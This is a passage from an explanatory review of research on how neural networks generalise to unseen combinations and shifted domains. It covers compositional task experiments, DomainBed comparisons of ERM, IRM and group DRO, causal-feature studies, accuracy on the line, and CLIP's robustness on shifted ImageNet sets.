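Suppose an image can show any of ten shapes in any of ten colours, which makes 100 possible combinations. A training set's volume is its number of images, its variety is the number of different shapes, colours and combinations in those images, and its coverage is the share of the 100 combinations that it contains. A training set of a million pictures of red squares has a large volume, almost no variety and a coverage of 1%.

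### Learning composed tasks

The most optimistic results come from Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They built artificial tasks from M modules, each of which is a table of weights Θ. A task combines at most K of them:

y = Ω · ReLU[(z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M) · x]

Here x is a list of 16 input numbers and y is a list of 16 outputs. The numbers z₁ to z_M set how strongly each module contributes, and at most K of them are nonzero. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a fixed table shared by all tasks. An ordinary feedforward network had to predict y from x and a description of the task. Its design did not reflect the division into modules.

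The number of combinations grows very quickly. There are 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16, and more than 900,000 ways to choose six out of 32. Redhardt and colleagues held out between 12.5% and 99.9% of the tasks and tested the network on those. Performance on the held-out tasks improved as the number of training tasks grew, and the number needed for near-perfect performance grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Larger networks also did better if there were enough training tasks, even though a larger network can also memorise more. The results were similar for a second family of tasks, in which an agent moves around a grid according to a mixture of preferences.

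The network was trained on fresh examples of each task throughout, so the number of examples per task was never the limiting factor, and "more data" here means more tasks. Every combination defines a different function, so the network couldn't succeed just by matching the test task to an identical training task with a different name, a shortcut that Pruthi and colleagues found in other experiments.

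More tasks helped only if every module appeared in training and the modules did not split into groups that were never combined with each other. If modules 1 to 8 never mix with modules 9 to 16, two different families of tasks can produce the same training data, and no learner could tell them apart. Networks did much worse when either condition failed. They also did worse when a few modules were very rare, but not when a few were especially common.

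Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a standard network can represent the general solution cheaply. To approximate every task in the family to within an error of ε, it needs a number of neurons roughly proportional to

1/√ε + M

The main difficulty is multiplying numbers, because the network's neurons can only add and cut off negative values. The proof uses the identity ab = [(a + b)² − (a − b)²]/4 and approximates the squares with short straight line segments. Doubling the number of modules from 16 to 32 therefore roughly doubles the size of this part of the network, whereas the number of three-module combinations to memorise rises almost ninefold. The theorem doesn't show that training will find this compact solution, a question Redhardt and colleagues leave open.

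They also trained a linear decoder, which takes a weighted sum of a network's hidden activity, to identify which modules the current task used. The decoder worked well on held-out tasks when the network did, and their scores were correlated across networks. This was true even when the network had to infer the task from examples, so that a linear decoder could not identify the modules from the input. Some networks received the module weights directly in their input and still failed on new tasks. In those networks, the decoder could no longer recover this information from the deeper layers.

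### More of the same, or something new

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) were more pessimistic about data volume in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*. They trained a standard vision network to name two attributes of an image, such as colour and shape. Each attribute had n possible values, and each value appeared in training with k different values of the other attribute.

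Each of one attribute's three values appeared in training with two of the other attribute's three values, so training covered six of the nine combinations. The networks were almost perfect on those six, but their accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on the other three. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one attribute fell much less, by 3% to 17%. The researchers had picked the version of each network that did best on the test images, so these results, if anything, overstate the networks' performance.

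To test the effect of volume, they quadrupled the number of training images without adding any combinations. Accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. However, each value in this test was paired with only one other. As in the blue triangle problem, the images don't show which label refers to colour and which to shape, however many there are, so this failure is weak evidence about volume in general.

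Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* They trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to draw four shapes in eight colours. Increasing the number of training images from 5,000 to 15,000 did not consistently improve accuracy on unseen combinations of shape and colour, even when each shape had appeared in several colours. Spreading the same number of images over more combinations did improve accuracy. D'Amario and colleagues had also found that adding more images of the same combinations did not help.

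Variety helped Uselis and colleagues' networks too. Accuracy rose when they increased the number of values while leaving out only one partner for each. This also increased coverage, which is 67% for three values and 90% for ten, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having more values. Accuracy also rose when they kept the number of values fixed and added combinations.

Sethi and colleagues varied the numbers of shapes and colours while keeping the total at about 15,000 images, which helps show whether networks need a certain share of the combinations or a certain number. Accuracy on unseen combinations was near 40% when each shape had appeared in two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more. Six colours are 75% of a set of eight, but when there were 16 colours, training on half of the combinations gave each shape eight colours and was always enough. The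 required share may therefore fall as the number of possible colours grows, although two palette sizes are too few to establish a trend. The exception was models that had to draw a given number of a given shape, which did badly on new combinations even at 75% coverage, mostly because they drew objects that touched.

### Why volume sometimes seems to work

An older study of language found that more training data did help. Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020), in *-CFQ*, generated much larger versions of CFQ, the benchmark of questions about films, and trained transformers on between 10,000 and almost 900,000 examples. They also varied how differently the training and test questions combined the same grammatical rules. Even a moderate difference made the error rate about ten times as high as on a random split, at every training size. Errors on the random split levelled off after 100,000 to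 300,000 examples, but errors on the harder splits were still falling at the largest sizes.

This probably doesn't contradict the experiments on images. A larger sample of generated questions contains new combinations as well as more examples of old ones, so the amount and variety of data grew together. Tsarkov and colleagues also kept the network's size and the number of training steps fixed, which may have limited what the network could learn from the largest sets.

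*Effective Frontiers* (2026) offers a mathematical account of how volume can buy variety. Suppose that the r-th most common pattern in the data has a frequency proportional to 1/r^α, with α greater than 1, and that a network learns a pattern once it has seen it often enough. A sample of D examples then covers roughly the D^(1/α) most common patterns. The patterns it misses account for a share of the data proportional to

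D^(−(α−1)/α)

If α is 1.5, halving the remaining error takes eight times as much data. This calculation assumes that every pattern has some chance of turning up.

### When concepts add up

Uselis and colleagues also worked out how few combinations could be enough in the ideal case. In a linearly factored representation, the network's internal code for a red square is the sum of a code for "red" and a code for "square". Adding the codes for a red circle and a blue square, then subtracting the code for a blue circle, therefore gives the code for a red square, just as three scenes with lamps and vases determined the fourth in an additive image model. If there are ten shapes and ten colours, and each shape appears in two colours and each colour in two shapes, there are 20 combinations. If these link all the shapes and colours together, repeated additions and subtractions give the codes of the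 other 80. Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations per value (each shape or colour) are then enough to train a perfect linear classifier, provided that the codes for individual values are sufficiently independent.

The theorem requires the network to have a linearly factored representation already. Networks trained from scratch developed a strongly linear structure only when training covered more than about 75% of the combinations. Below about 10%, they relied on spurious features. Between these levels, a decoder trained on all the combinations could identify both attributes perfectly, but the network's own accuracy on unseen combinations was typically only 60% to 80%. For ten shapes and ten colours, a network might therefore need training on more than 75 combinations to develop the representation that makes 20 sufficient. The theorem is most useful when starting with features learned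 from other data. When Uselis and colleagues tried this with large pretrained vision models, the best ones scored over 90% on some attributes, but none was perfect.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) later proved a result in the other direction in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. If a linear classifier trained on any suitable subset of combinations handles all the rest, the representation must be linearly factored, and changing one attribute must move it at right angles to the movement caused by changing another. The proof covers attributes with two values each and requires the classifier to give exactly the same probabilities whichever suitable subset it trained on, which no real system is likely to do. Pretrained models fit the predicted structure only partly, scoring about 0.4 to 0.6 where 1 is a perfect fit, but those that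 fit it better were also more accurate on unseen combinations.

Linear structure is therefore a good sign that a network can recombine what it has learned. The evidence is only correlational, so researchers would have to alter the structure in a trained network to find out whether it causes this ability. Still, these networks developed linear structure without anyone designing it in, which weakens the case that modular architectures are necessary.

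### Larger networks

The evidence on model size is more mixed. *COGITAO* (2025) directly tests Redhardt and colleagues' claim on visual reasoning puzzles. With 100,000 training examples, increasing two types of network from 1 million to 25 million parameters made no noticeable difference to performance on unseen combinations. Size may help only once the training data are varied enough to make the general solution easier to represent than a memorised one. The puzzles may also be harder for these networks than Redhardt and colleagues' tasks.

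Architecture still mattered in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, where transformers needed fewer training tasks than plain feedforward networks. They accept that built-in structure can reduce the amount of training data needed, but they disagree with Bengio's programme about whether such structure is necessary.

### Does coverage only shrink the shift?

A critic could object that wider coverage avoids the problem of OOD generalisation without solving it. If a network has to be trained on 75% of all combinations, most of the combinations it later receives will have been in its training data. The approach also becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. Ten attributes with ten values each give ten billion combinations, so the training data would have to include 7.5 billion of them.

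The best reply is that the number of combinations a network must see can grow far more slowly than the number that exist. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, prove this for tasks that consist of T steps with D options at each step. There are Dᵀ such tasks, but a suitable learner needs only about

D · ln(100·D·T)

randomly chosen ones in training, if it has unlimited examples of each and then sees a few examples of the new task. For ten steps with ten options each, that is 93 tasks out of ten billion.

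One experiment trained transformers on a puzzle about strings of 15 binary digits. The network had to work out from examples whether seven secret positions contained an odd number of ones. After training on about 122 sets of positions, it was more than 95% accurate on the other 6,300 or so. It reached this accuracy only when the examples showed, after each secret position, whether the count so far was odd. In a smaller puzzle without these intermediate results, networks did little better than guessing, however many sets of positions they trained on.

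Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, similarly found that a simulated robot needed training on only a fraction of the possible tasks. The robot had to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 tasks. After training on eight tasks that included every object, container and button at least once, it succeeded in 24% of attempts at the others. After training on 16 tasks chosen to include every pair once, such as each object with each button, it succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at the other 48. Training on all 64 tasks with the same total number of demonstrations gave a success rate of 78.6%.

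These results answer much of the objection, because the networks succeeded on thousands of unseen combinations, or dozens in the robot's case. But they needed different kinds of coverage. Abedsoltan and colleagues' network scored 96.2% on tasks with a pair of positions that had never occurred together, but only 45.6%, no better than guessing, when one position had never occurred in second place. The robot needed to see the pairs, perhaps because it received the whole instruction at once and had to learn which part applied at each moment, whereas the transformer learned each step separately from the intermediate results. Consistent with this, a single demonstration of each task raised the success rate of a robot with sparse training from 0.4% to 54.7%, which suggests that it could already make the movements but had not learned when to use them.

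Even when the amount of data needed grows slowly, it can become large. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) analyses networks that generalise only by recognising interchangeable fragments. The data they need grow as n^c, where n is the number of basic symbols and c is between 2 and 2.5, so doubling the number of symbols requires at least four times as much data. Larger models and different architectures changed this growth rate very little.

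Covering combinations in the training data also does little to help models handle values outside the training range. Sethi and colleagues' models learned to draw circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, and could also draw circles with a radius of 24 pixels but not 27. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images didn't extend the range.

In all these experiments, the researchers could choose which combinations to include. With natural data, it is hard even to check whether a dataset covers every important pair. Uselis and colleagues counted pairs of nouns and adjectives in the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images, and found that most possible pairs never occurred.

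## Comparisons of training methods on real changes of domain

In artificial tasks, researchers decide which combinations to leave out of training. Real photographs and patient records differ in many ways at once, and nobody can list all the differences. To compare training methods on such data, researchers collect examples from several domains, train on all but one, and test on the one they left out, repeating this until each domain has been the test. They call this task domain generalisation. The PACS dataset, for instance, contains seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, so a network might have to recognise a dog in a sketch without having trained on any sketches.

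A fair comparison also needs equal effort in tuning each method. Every method's results depend on its settings, such as the size of each training step or the strength of a penalty. If researchers tune their new method for weeks but run ERM once with default settings, the new method may score higher for that reason alone.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a standard set of tests, to prevent this. It has seven image datasets, including two variants of MNIST with coloured or rotated digits, PACS, and Terra Incognita, which contains photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras in different places. The first version compared ERM with eight other methods. These included invariant risk minimisation (IRM), several methods that make the network's features statistically similar in every domain (such as CORAL and MMD), and group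 distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which gives more weight to the domains with the largest errors. The researchers tried each method with 20 randomly chosen settings for each test domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

### Choosing a model without the test domain

Training with 20 settings produces 20 networks, and the experimenter has to choose one. In ordinary machine learning, the obvious choice is the network that does best on held-back data from the same distribution as the test data, but in domain generalisation no such data should be available. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore tried three selection rules. The first was to choose the network that did best on held-back examples from the training domains, the second was to choose the settings that worked best when they left out each training domain in turn, and the third was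 to choose the network that did best on examples from the test domain. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of five of the nine methods across all seven datasets.

| Method | Held-back training examples | Training domains left out in turn | Test-domain examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
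| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

No method beat ERM by more than one percentage point on average under any of the rules, but the choice of rule greatly changed the results on some datasets. On the coloured digits, averaged over all three test environments, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% when the researchers chose networks using training domains. When they used test-domain examples instead, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%.

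IRM benefits so much because the strength of its penalty determines whether the network relies on colour or ignores it. Labelled examples from the test environment show which is better, so using them to choose the strength already supplies much of the answer. ERM has no comparable setting and gains less from them. Anyone who had such examples could also train on them, which might work better than either method. IRM's small lead over ERM in the last column of the table comes entirely from the coloured digits. On the other six datasets, IRM was 1.8 points behind on average.

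However, using the training domains to choose a network also introduces a bias. In the original two training environments, colour predicts the label better than shape does, so this rule selects networks that rely on colour over the shape-based networks that IRM was designed to produce. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its settings, and that any such choice rests on an assumption about the new domain that nobody can test in advance.

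Their ERM networks also beat the best results they found in earlier papers. On PACS, for example, ERM scored 85.7%, compared with a previous best of 84.5%. They suspect that the improvement came from a larger network, careful tuning and stronger data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images). They don't claim to have refuted the earlier work, since other methods might also improve with these changes. But in their own experiments, which treated every method the same way, none was clearly better than the others.

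*WILDS* (2021) extended such tests to ten datasets with changes that occur in practice. The datasets include 455,954 images of tissue from five hospitals and 203,029 photographs from 323 wildlife cameras. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), WILDS showed that even methods that did very well on synthetic tasks still had large gaps in performance on natural shifts.

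### Claims of progress in 2025 and 2026

Many papers report that newer methods beat ERM on DomainBed, but the gains are often about as large as the differences between papers in ERM's own score. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ERM scores 83.8% on PACS. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) copies a score of 85.5% from earlier work instead of running ERM again. IRM's scores in the two papers differ by 2.4 points. A two-point gain over a copied baseline may therefore come from differences in software or tuning.

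A larger or better pretrained network can also raise scores by itself. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) note that when methods start from networks pretrained on web-scale data, it is unclear whether the methods are improving or only the pretraining.

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) isolates the effect of the training method by freezing the pretrained network and training only what sits on top of it. It reports average improvements of 2.1 to 4.2 points on three datasets for a method designed to find causal features, while IRM did no better than ERM overall. The comparison is well controlled, but ERM scored only 62.2% on PACS in this setup, compared with the 85.7% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached by training the whole network. The result therefore doesn't show that the method would improve on a strong baseline.

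Another candidate is geometric rate–distortion invariance (RDI), which researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. RDI treats each class as a small plane in the network's feature space, covering the directions in which examples of that class vary. A class's plane may tilt differently in different domains. Training aligns these planes and keeps them from collapsing, which would lose information that distinguishes the classes.

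A Chinese news article, *新算法实现AI精准跨域判别* (甘, 2026), reports that RDI's average accuracy on DomainBed was significantly higher than that of the mainstream invariance methods. The abstract of *Geometric Rate–Distortion Invariance for Domain Generalization* makes the more modest claim that RDI is "competitive with strong DG [domain generalisation] baselines". Both can be true, because invariance methods such as IRM often do worse than ERM on these datasets, so beating them is easier than beating every strong competitor.

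Theory also gives reason for caution about methods based on the geometry of classes. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studies a related objective that compresses each class and pushes different classes apart. It proves that a network can come arbitrarily close to the best possible value by using only a spurious feature, and then get almost every answer wrong when that feature reverses. Requiring the same geometry to be optimal in every training domain doesn't prevent this. The theorem concerns a different objective from RDI's, but the underlying difficulty is general, because cows and camels can form two compact, well-separated groups in feature space even if the network uses only the grass and sand behind them.

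### Averaging, reweighting and retraining

Some simpler methods have shown gains, although several use information that ERM doesn't get.

Of these methods, weight averaging requires the least beyond ordinary training. It averages a network's parameters over many training steps and uses the resulting network. The usual explanation for its benefit is that the average tends to lie in a flat region, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the error. A network there may also be less sensitive to small changes in the data. HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Terraincognita*, a leaderboard for the wildlife photographs, includes results for one method with and without SWAD, a form of weight averaging. With the same pretrained network, the method scores 65% with SWAD and 60.7% without it. This is only one pair of results, but the gain is larger than most of the differences in DomainBed.

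Group DRO is more targeted, because it minimises the error of the worst group instead of the average error. Waterbirds, a standard dataset for testing it, contains land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. In training, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. Suppose one rule classifies the background, and another classifies the bird itself and is right 90% of the time in every group. ERM selects the background rule because it is right for 95% of the training images, but that rule misclassifies every water bird on land. Group DRO selects the bird rule because its error in the worst group is lower, but the method requires a background label for every training image.

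The poor results for group DRO in DomainBed don't contradict this. The groups in DomainBed were whole domains, such as photographs or cartoons, and giving some domains more weight doesn't necessarily expose a spurious feature that is equally misleading in all of them. Even with good group labels, such methods help under only some types of shift.

In 2022 Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson found that networks trained with ERM to classify birds often learn useful features of the bird as well as the background, but give the background too much weight. They retrained only the final layer on a small set of images in which the background didn't predict the bird, and froze the rest of the network. This method, called last-layer retraining, matched or beat much more complicated methods on standard tests of spurious features.

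| Method | What it needs beyond ordinary labelled data |
|---|---|
| Weight averaging | Nothing |
| IRM, CORAL and MMD | The domain of each training example |
| Group DRO | The group of each training example |
| Last-layer retraining | A small dataset in which the spurious feature doesn't predict the label |

Comparing these methods with ERM on accuracy alone is therefore misleading. For this reason, *$A^2$* (2026) lists methods that need group labels during training separately. Its own method, which classifies zoomed-in parts of images, was more accurate for the worst-off group on three of five benchmarks than a classifier that applied a large pretrained network to the full image. Someone who can name the spurious feature and collect a few hundred counterexamples has already solved much of the problem. A hospital that suspects a particular metal marker on its X-rays may be able to do this,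 but the approach doesn't help with spurious features that nobody has noticed.

### Do causal features travel better?

All these methods change how a network trains. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested the causal hypothesis more directly by changing which features the model may use. Its 16 prediction tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data are tables with named columns such as age and education, so Nastl and Hardt could consult existing research on what causes what, which is hardly possible with pixels.

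For each task, they sorted the features into overlapping groups:

- Causal features almost certainly influence the outcome, and the outcome is unlikely to influence them.
- Arguably causal features include all of these, along with features that plausibly influence the outcome or that both influence it and depend on it.
- Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the outcome.

One task is to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, in racial groups that the training data left out. The researchers counted four of the 25 features as causal: sex, education, former smoking and marital status. They classed obesity and exercise as arguably causal, because both affect the risk of diabetes but people also change their habits after a diagnosis. They classed high blood pressure and heart disease as anti-causal.

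On each set of features, they then trained many kinds of model, including decision-tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for domain generalisation. They gave each method 50 tuning trials and chose the final models by their accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. The main results are based on about 42,000 trained models.

Models that used all the features had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, in all 16 tasks, inside and outside the training domains. Models that used the arguably causal features did at least as well in every task as those that used the strictly causal ones. In seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone. In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain.

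Causal features didn't reduce the drop in accuracy between domains either. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly larger with causal features than with all features. The one apparent exception was predicting deaths in hospital, where the causal model had a smaller drop because it predicted the same outcome for everyone. IRM and four other causal training methods did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction, which searches for causes by comparing environments, reported any causes in only one of six tasks.

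Because the researchers could have misclassified some features, they removed each causal feature in turn and added single features to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. These checks required another 468,000 models. Almost no subset significantly beat the full set. The exceptions were all in the task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, where some models improved without the feature that identifies the skill being tested. That skill is clearly a cause of the result, so the exceptions do not support the causal hypothesis.

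*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) reran several of the same tasks with randomly chosen settings. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model and test | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, training domains | 81.2 | 84.8 | 85.2 |
| Decision trees, new domain | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network, training domains | 80.5 | 81.9 | 83.6 |
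| Neural network, new domain | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |

Nearly all the gain in new domains comes from moving from the strict list to the inclusive one. Adding the remaining features raises the score by 0.3 points for decision trees and lowers it by half a point for the neural network. The study is therefore strong evidence against using only a short list of undisputed causes, but much weaker evidence against using every plausible cause. The theorems about robustness also assume that the model has all the direct causes, and the strict lists, such as the five features out of 7,491 for deaths in hospital, were probably far from complete.

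### Hidden causes or mild shifts?

Reddy and colleagues attribute the results to hidden confounding, in which an unmeasured variable affects both the features and the outcome. In the task of predicting who receives food stamps, for example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who gets the benefit. If the policies differ between states, the relation between income and food stamps differs too, even though income is a cause of receiving them. No predictor based on income alone is invariant across those states.

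Suppose that an outcome Y rises by one whenever a feature X rises by one, but that a hidden variable pushes them in opposite directions between regions. X averages 0 in one region and 5 in another, while Y averages 10 and 5. A model trained on the pooled data would wrongly conclude that Y falls as X rises. A model that knows the true effect of X, but not the hidden variable, would learn Y = X + 5 as its best compromise. In a new region where X averages 10 and Y averages 0, it would be wrong by 15 on average. If the model also receives the regional average of X, it can learn

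Y = X − 2 × (regional average of X) + 10

which is right in all three regions. The regional average isn't a cause of Y, but it stands in for the hidden variable. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, such averages similarly helped a model to recover the true relation, and a further feature related to the hidden variable helped more. This offers a good reason to keep features that aren't causes. Using the average requires unlabelled data from the new region, however, which domain generalisation normally rules out.

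Hidden confounding is a less certain explanation for the 16 tasks. Reddy and colleagues infer it because the features, the outcomes and the relations between them all change across domains, but other causes could produce the same pattern. Some of their measurements also can't be right. In seven of eight datasets, they estimate the change in the relation between features and outcome at about two units of information, but a yes-or-no outcome can carry at most one bit.

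A defender of causal features could instead reply that the shifts were too mild. In the earlier example with two variables, the noise in a symptom had to become twelve times as large before the causal predictor did as well as the one that used the symptom. Nastl and Hardt accept this point. In their own simulations, too, causal features do better only after a strong shift. They say their findings do not contradict the theory, but they question whether real data of this kind meet its assumptions.

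The mildness of the shifts alone doesn't explain the results well. It accounts for the lower accuracy of causal predictors, but one would still expect them to lose less accuracy than other models in a new domain, and in seven tasks they lost significantly more. An invariant predictor can lose accuracy if the new domain has more borderline cases, but missing or hidden causes seem a more natural explanation for such a consistent pattern. If the shifts were only too mild, causal predictors should outperform other models under larger ones, whereas larger shifts could make causal predictors less accurate too if hidden confounders change between domains.

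Nastl and Hardt argue that supporters of causal methods must now find real datasets where those methods succeed. They suggest candidates such as predicting deaths after a hospital changes its record system. They also note that social scientists rarely expect causal effects to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less in California.

### Accuracy on the line

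ERM's strong results fit a wider pattern, known as "accuracy on the line", in which models that do better on familiar data also tend to do better after a shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted the accuracy of many models on familiar data against their accuracy after a shift. For many datasets, the points lay close to a straight line after rescaling, even though the models differed in architecture, settings, amount of training data and length of training. All the models may lose accuracy after the shift, but their ranking stays roughly the same. If the pattern always held, the best way to prepare for a new domain would be to improve ordinary accuracy. Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations in some cases, including the tissue images from different hospitals in WILDS.

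When nobody has data from the new domain, models' ordinary scores on the original data offer a practical way to choose between them, and a more elaborate method may not add much. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) scores a chest X-ray model by how little its output changes between two X-rays of the same patient, compared with X-rays of different patients. This score ranked 44 models in much the same order as their performance on three external datasets, with a rank correlation of about 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. But in a direct comparison, it was not significantly better than the models' ordinary scores. Other methods for predicting performance after a shift use unlabelled examples from the new domain. *ODP Bench* (2025) found that most of them work well on artificially corrupted images but generally fail on natural shifts.

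Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels in the training data can reverse the usual positive relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy after a shift. They used satellite images with a spurious link between the region and the type of building or land use, and gave half of the training images noisy labels. They trained more than 400 networks in all. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy after the shift. The relation was positive without the noise, and positive but weaker when they stopped training before the networks had memorised the wrong labels.

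To memorise a wrong label, a model has to use details that have nothing to do with the task. Each detail may have little influence, but a shift can change many of them together. Suppose a classifier gives a correct answer with a score of 2, and any score below 0 is wrong. It also gives a weight of 0.1 to each of several irrelevant features, and the shift moves each by about 1 in the harmful direction. With 10 such features, the score falls to about 1 and the answer stays correct, but with 40 it falls to about −2. Random variation between the features largely cancels out, while the systematic changes add up. Sanyal and colleagues prove a more general version of this for linear classifiers. In their simulations, more training data with noisy labels raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it after the shift, because the model had more wrong labels to memorise.

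Noise on this scale is extreme, and the effect also requires a spurious feature. The result shows a risk with large, carelessly labelled datasets more than it describes typical ones.

### Do the benchmarks test the right thing?

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that ERM does best on many benchmarks because they don't contain the kind of shift that would hurt it. The coloured digits, for example, expose a network's reliance on colour only because colour is less reliable than shape in the test environment. If colour had stayed more reliable, networks that relied on it would have scored higher.

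Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals whether a model relies on spurious features. An earlier version of the argument, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes the main condition as a spurious correlation that reverses or weakens enough in the new domain. When the conditions hold, exploiting the spurious feature raises a model's accuracy in the training domains and lowers it in the test domain, so the two accuracies should not have a strong positive correlation across models. They do in most of the leading benchmarks the team examined, and the team concludes that these benchmarks can't show whether a method protects against spurious features. *Spawrious* (2023) had already pointed out that most DomainBed datasets contain no explicit spurious correlation.

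The argument matters most where relying on such features is dangerous. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. A model that relies on the tube will do well on most test images but can miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Stanford HAI also warns that an average over many datasets, like DomainBed's headline score, can hide failures on the few that do test for this kind of reliance.

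IRM looks much better when researchers deliberately reverse a spurious correlation in the test. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) added three kinds of spurious clue to three text datasets and then reversed them in the test. IRM beat ERM in all nine cases, by between 6.9 and 58.1 percentage points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on familiar data. In similar tests on medical data, however, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that special methods clearly beat ERM only when the spurious correlation was extreme, and that they still did much worse than a model trained on data without the spurious clue.

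One could object that this way of choosing benchmarks favours the remedy, since researchers who keep only the tests on which ordinary training does badly will find that it needs replacing. Benchmarks with accuracy on the line may be poor tests of spurious features and still be a fair sample of the shifts that most users encounter. A benchmark built to contain harmful reversals can't be used to estimate how often they occur in practice.

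*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that higher accuracy on familiar data goes with lower accuracy on new data more often than overall scores suggest. The researchers searched standard test sets for groups of examples that showed this reversal. Such groups sometimes made up more than half of a test set, even though models with higher accuracy on familiar data did better on the set as a whole. The examples within each group also had recognisable content in common. Because the method looks specifically for examples that reverse the trend, the size of the groups may exaggerate the problem. Even so, a positive trend across a whole test set clearly doesn't mean that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do better on every part of it.

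## Tests of large pretrained models on unfamiliar inputs

DomainBed kept the training images fixed and varied the training method, whereas developers of large pretrained models mostly kept to standard methods and collected far more data, eventually including much of the public internet. Their models handle many shifts on which earlier networks failed. This may be because the models generalise further, or because fewer inputs are new to them. In the second case, the problem remains for inputs that the internet doesn't cover.

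### CLIP and the shifted versions of ImageNet

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced OpenAI's image-text model CLIP, an early sign that training on web data could make a model more accurate on shifted inputs than its ordinary accuracy would usually predict. CLIP has an image network and a text network, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. The training used a contrastive loss, which pulls the codes for an image and its own caption together and pushes the codes for mismatched pairs apart. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's code with the codes for phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and picks the closest. It can therefore sort images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, without training on ImageNet's labels.

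The table compares CLIP with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. It gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs, collected in the same way) | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | 37.7 | 88.9 |
| ObjectNet (household objects at odd angles and in odd places) | 32.6 | 72.3 |
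| ImageNet Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled an earlier network) | 2.7 | 77.1 |

The two models tie on ImageNet, but CLIP scores higher on every shifted set. Across seven such sets, CLIP models shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. The last row exaggerates the contrast, because ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because a similar ResNet had misclassified them.

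However, these sets are shifted relative to ImageNet, whereas CLIP was trained on images from the web, where sketches and sculptures are common. CLIP may do poorly on kinds of images that its training data doesn't cover. It read 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, fewer than a simple linear classifier trained on raw pixels, and OpenAI's researchers found almost no similar images in its training data. They concluded that CLIP had done little to fix brittle generalisation and had mostly avoided the problem by training on such varied data.

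### What CLIP's robustness depends on

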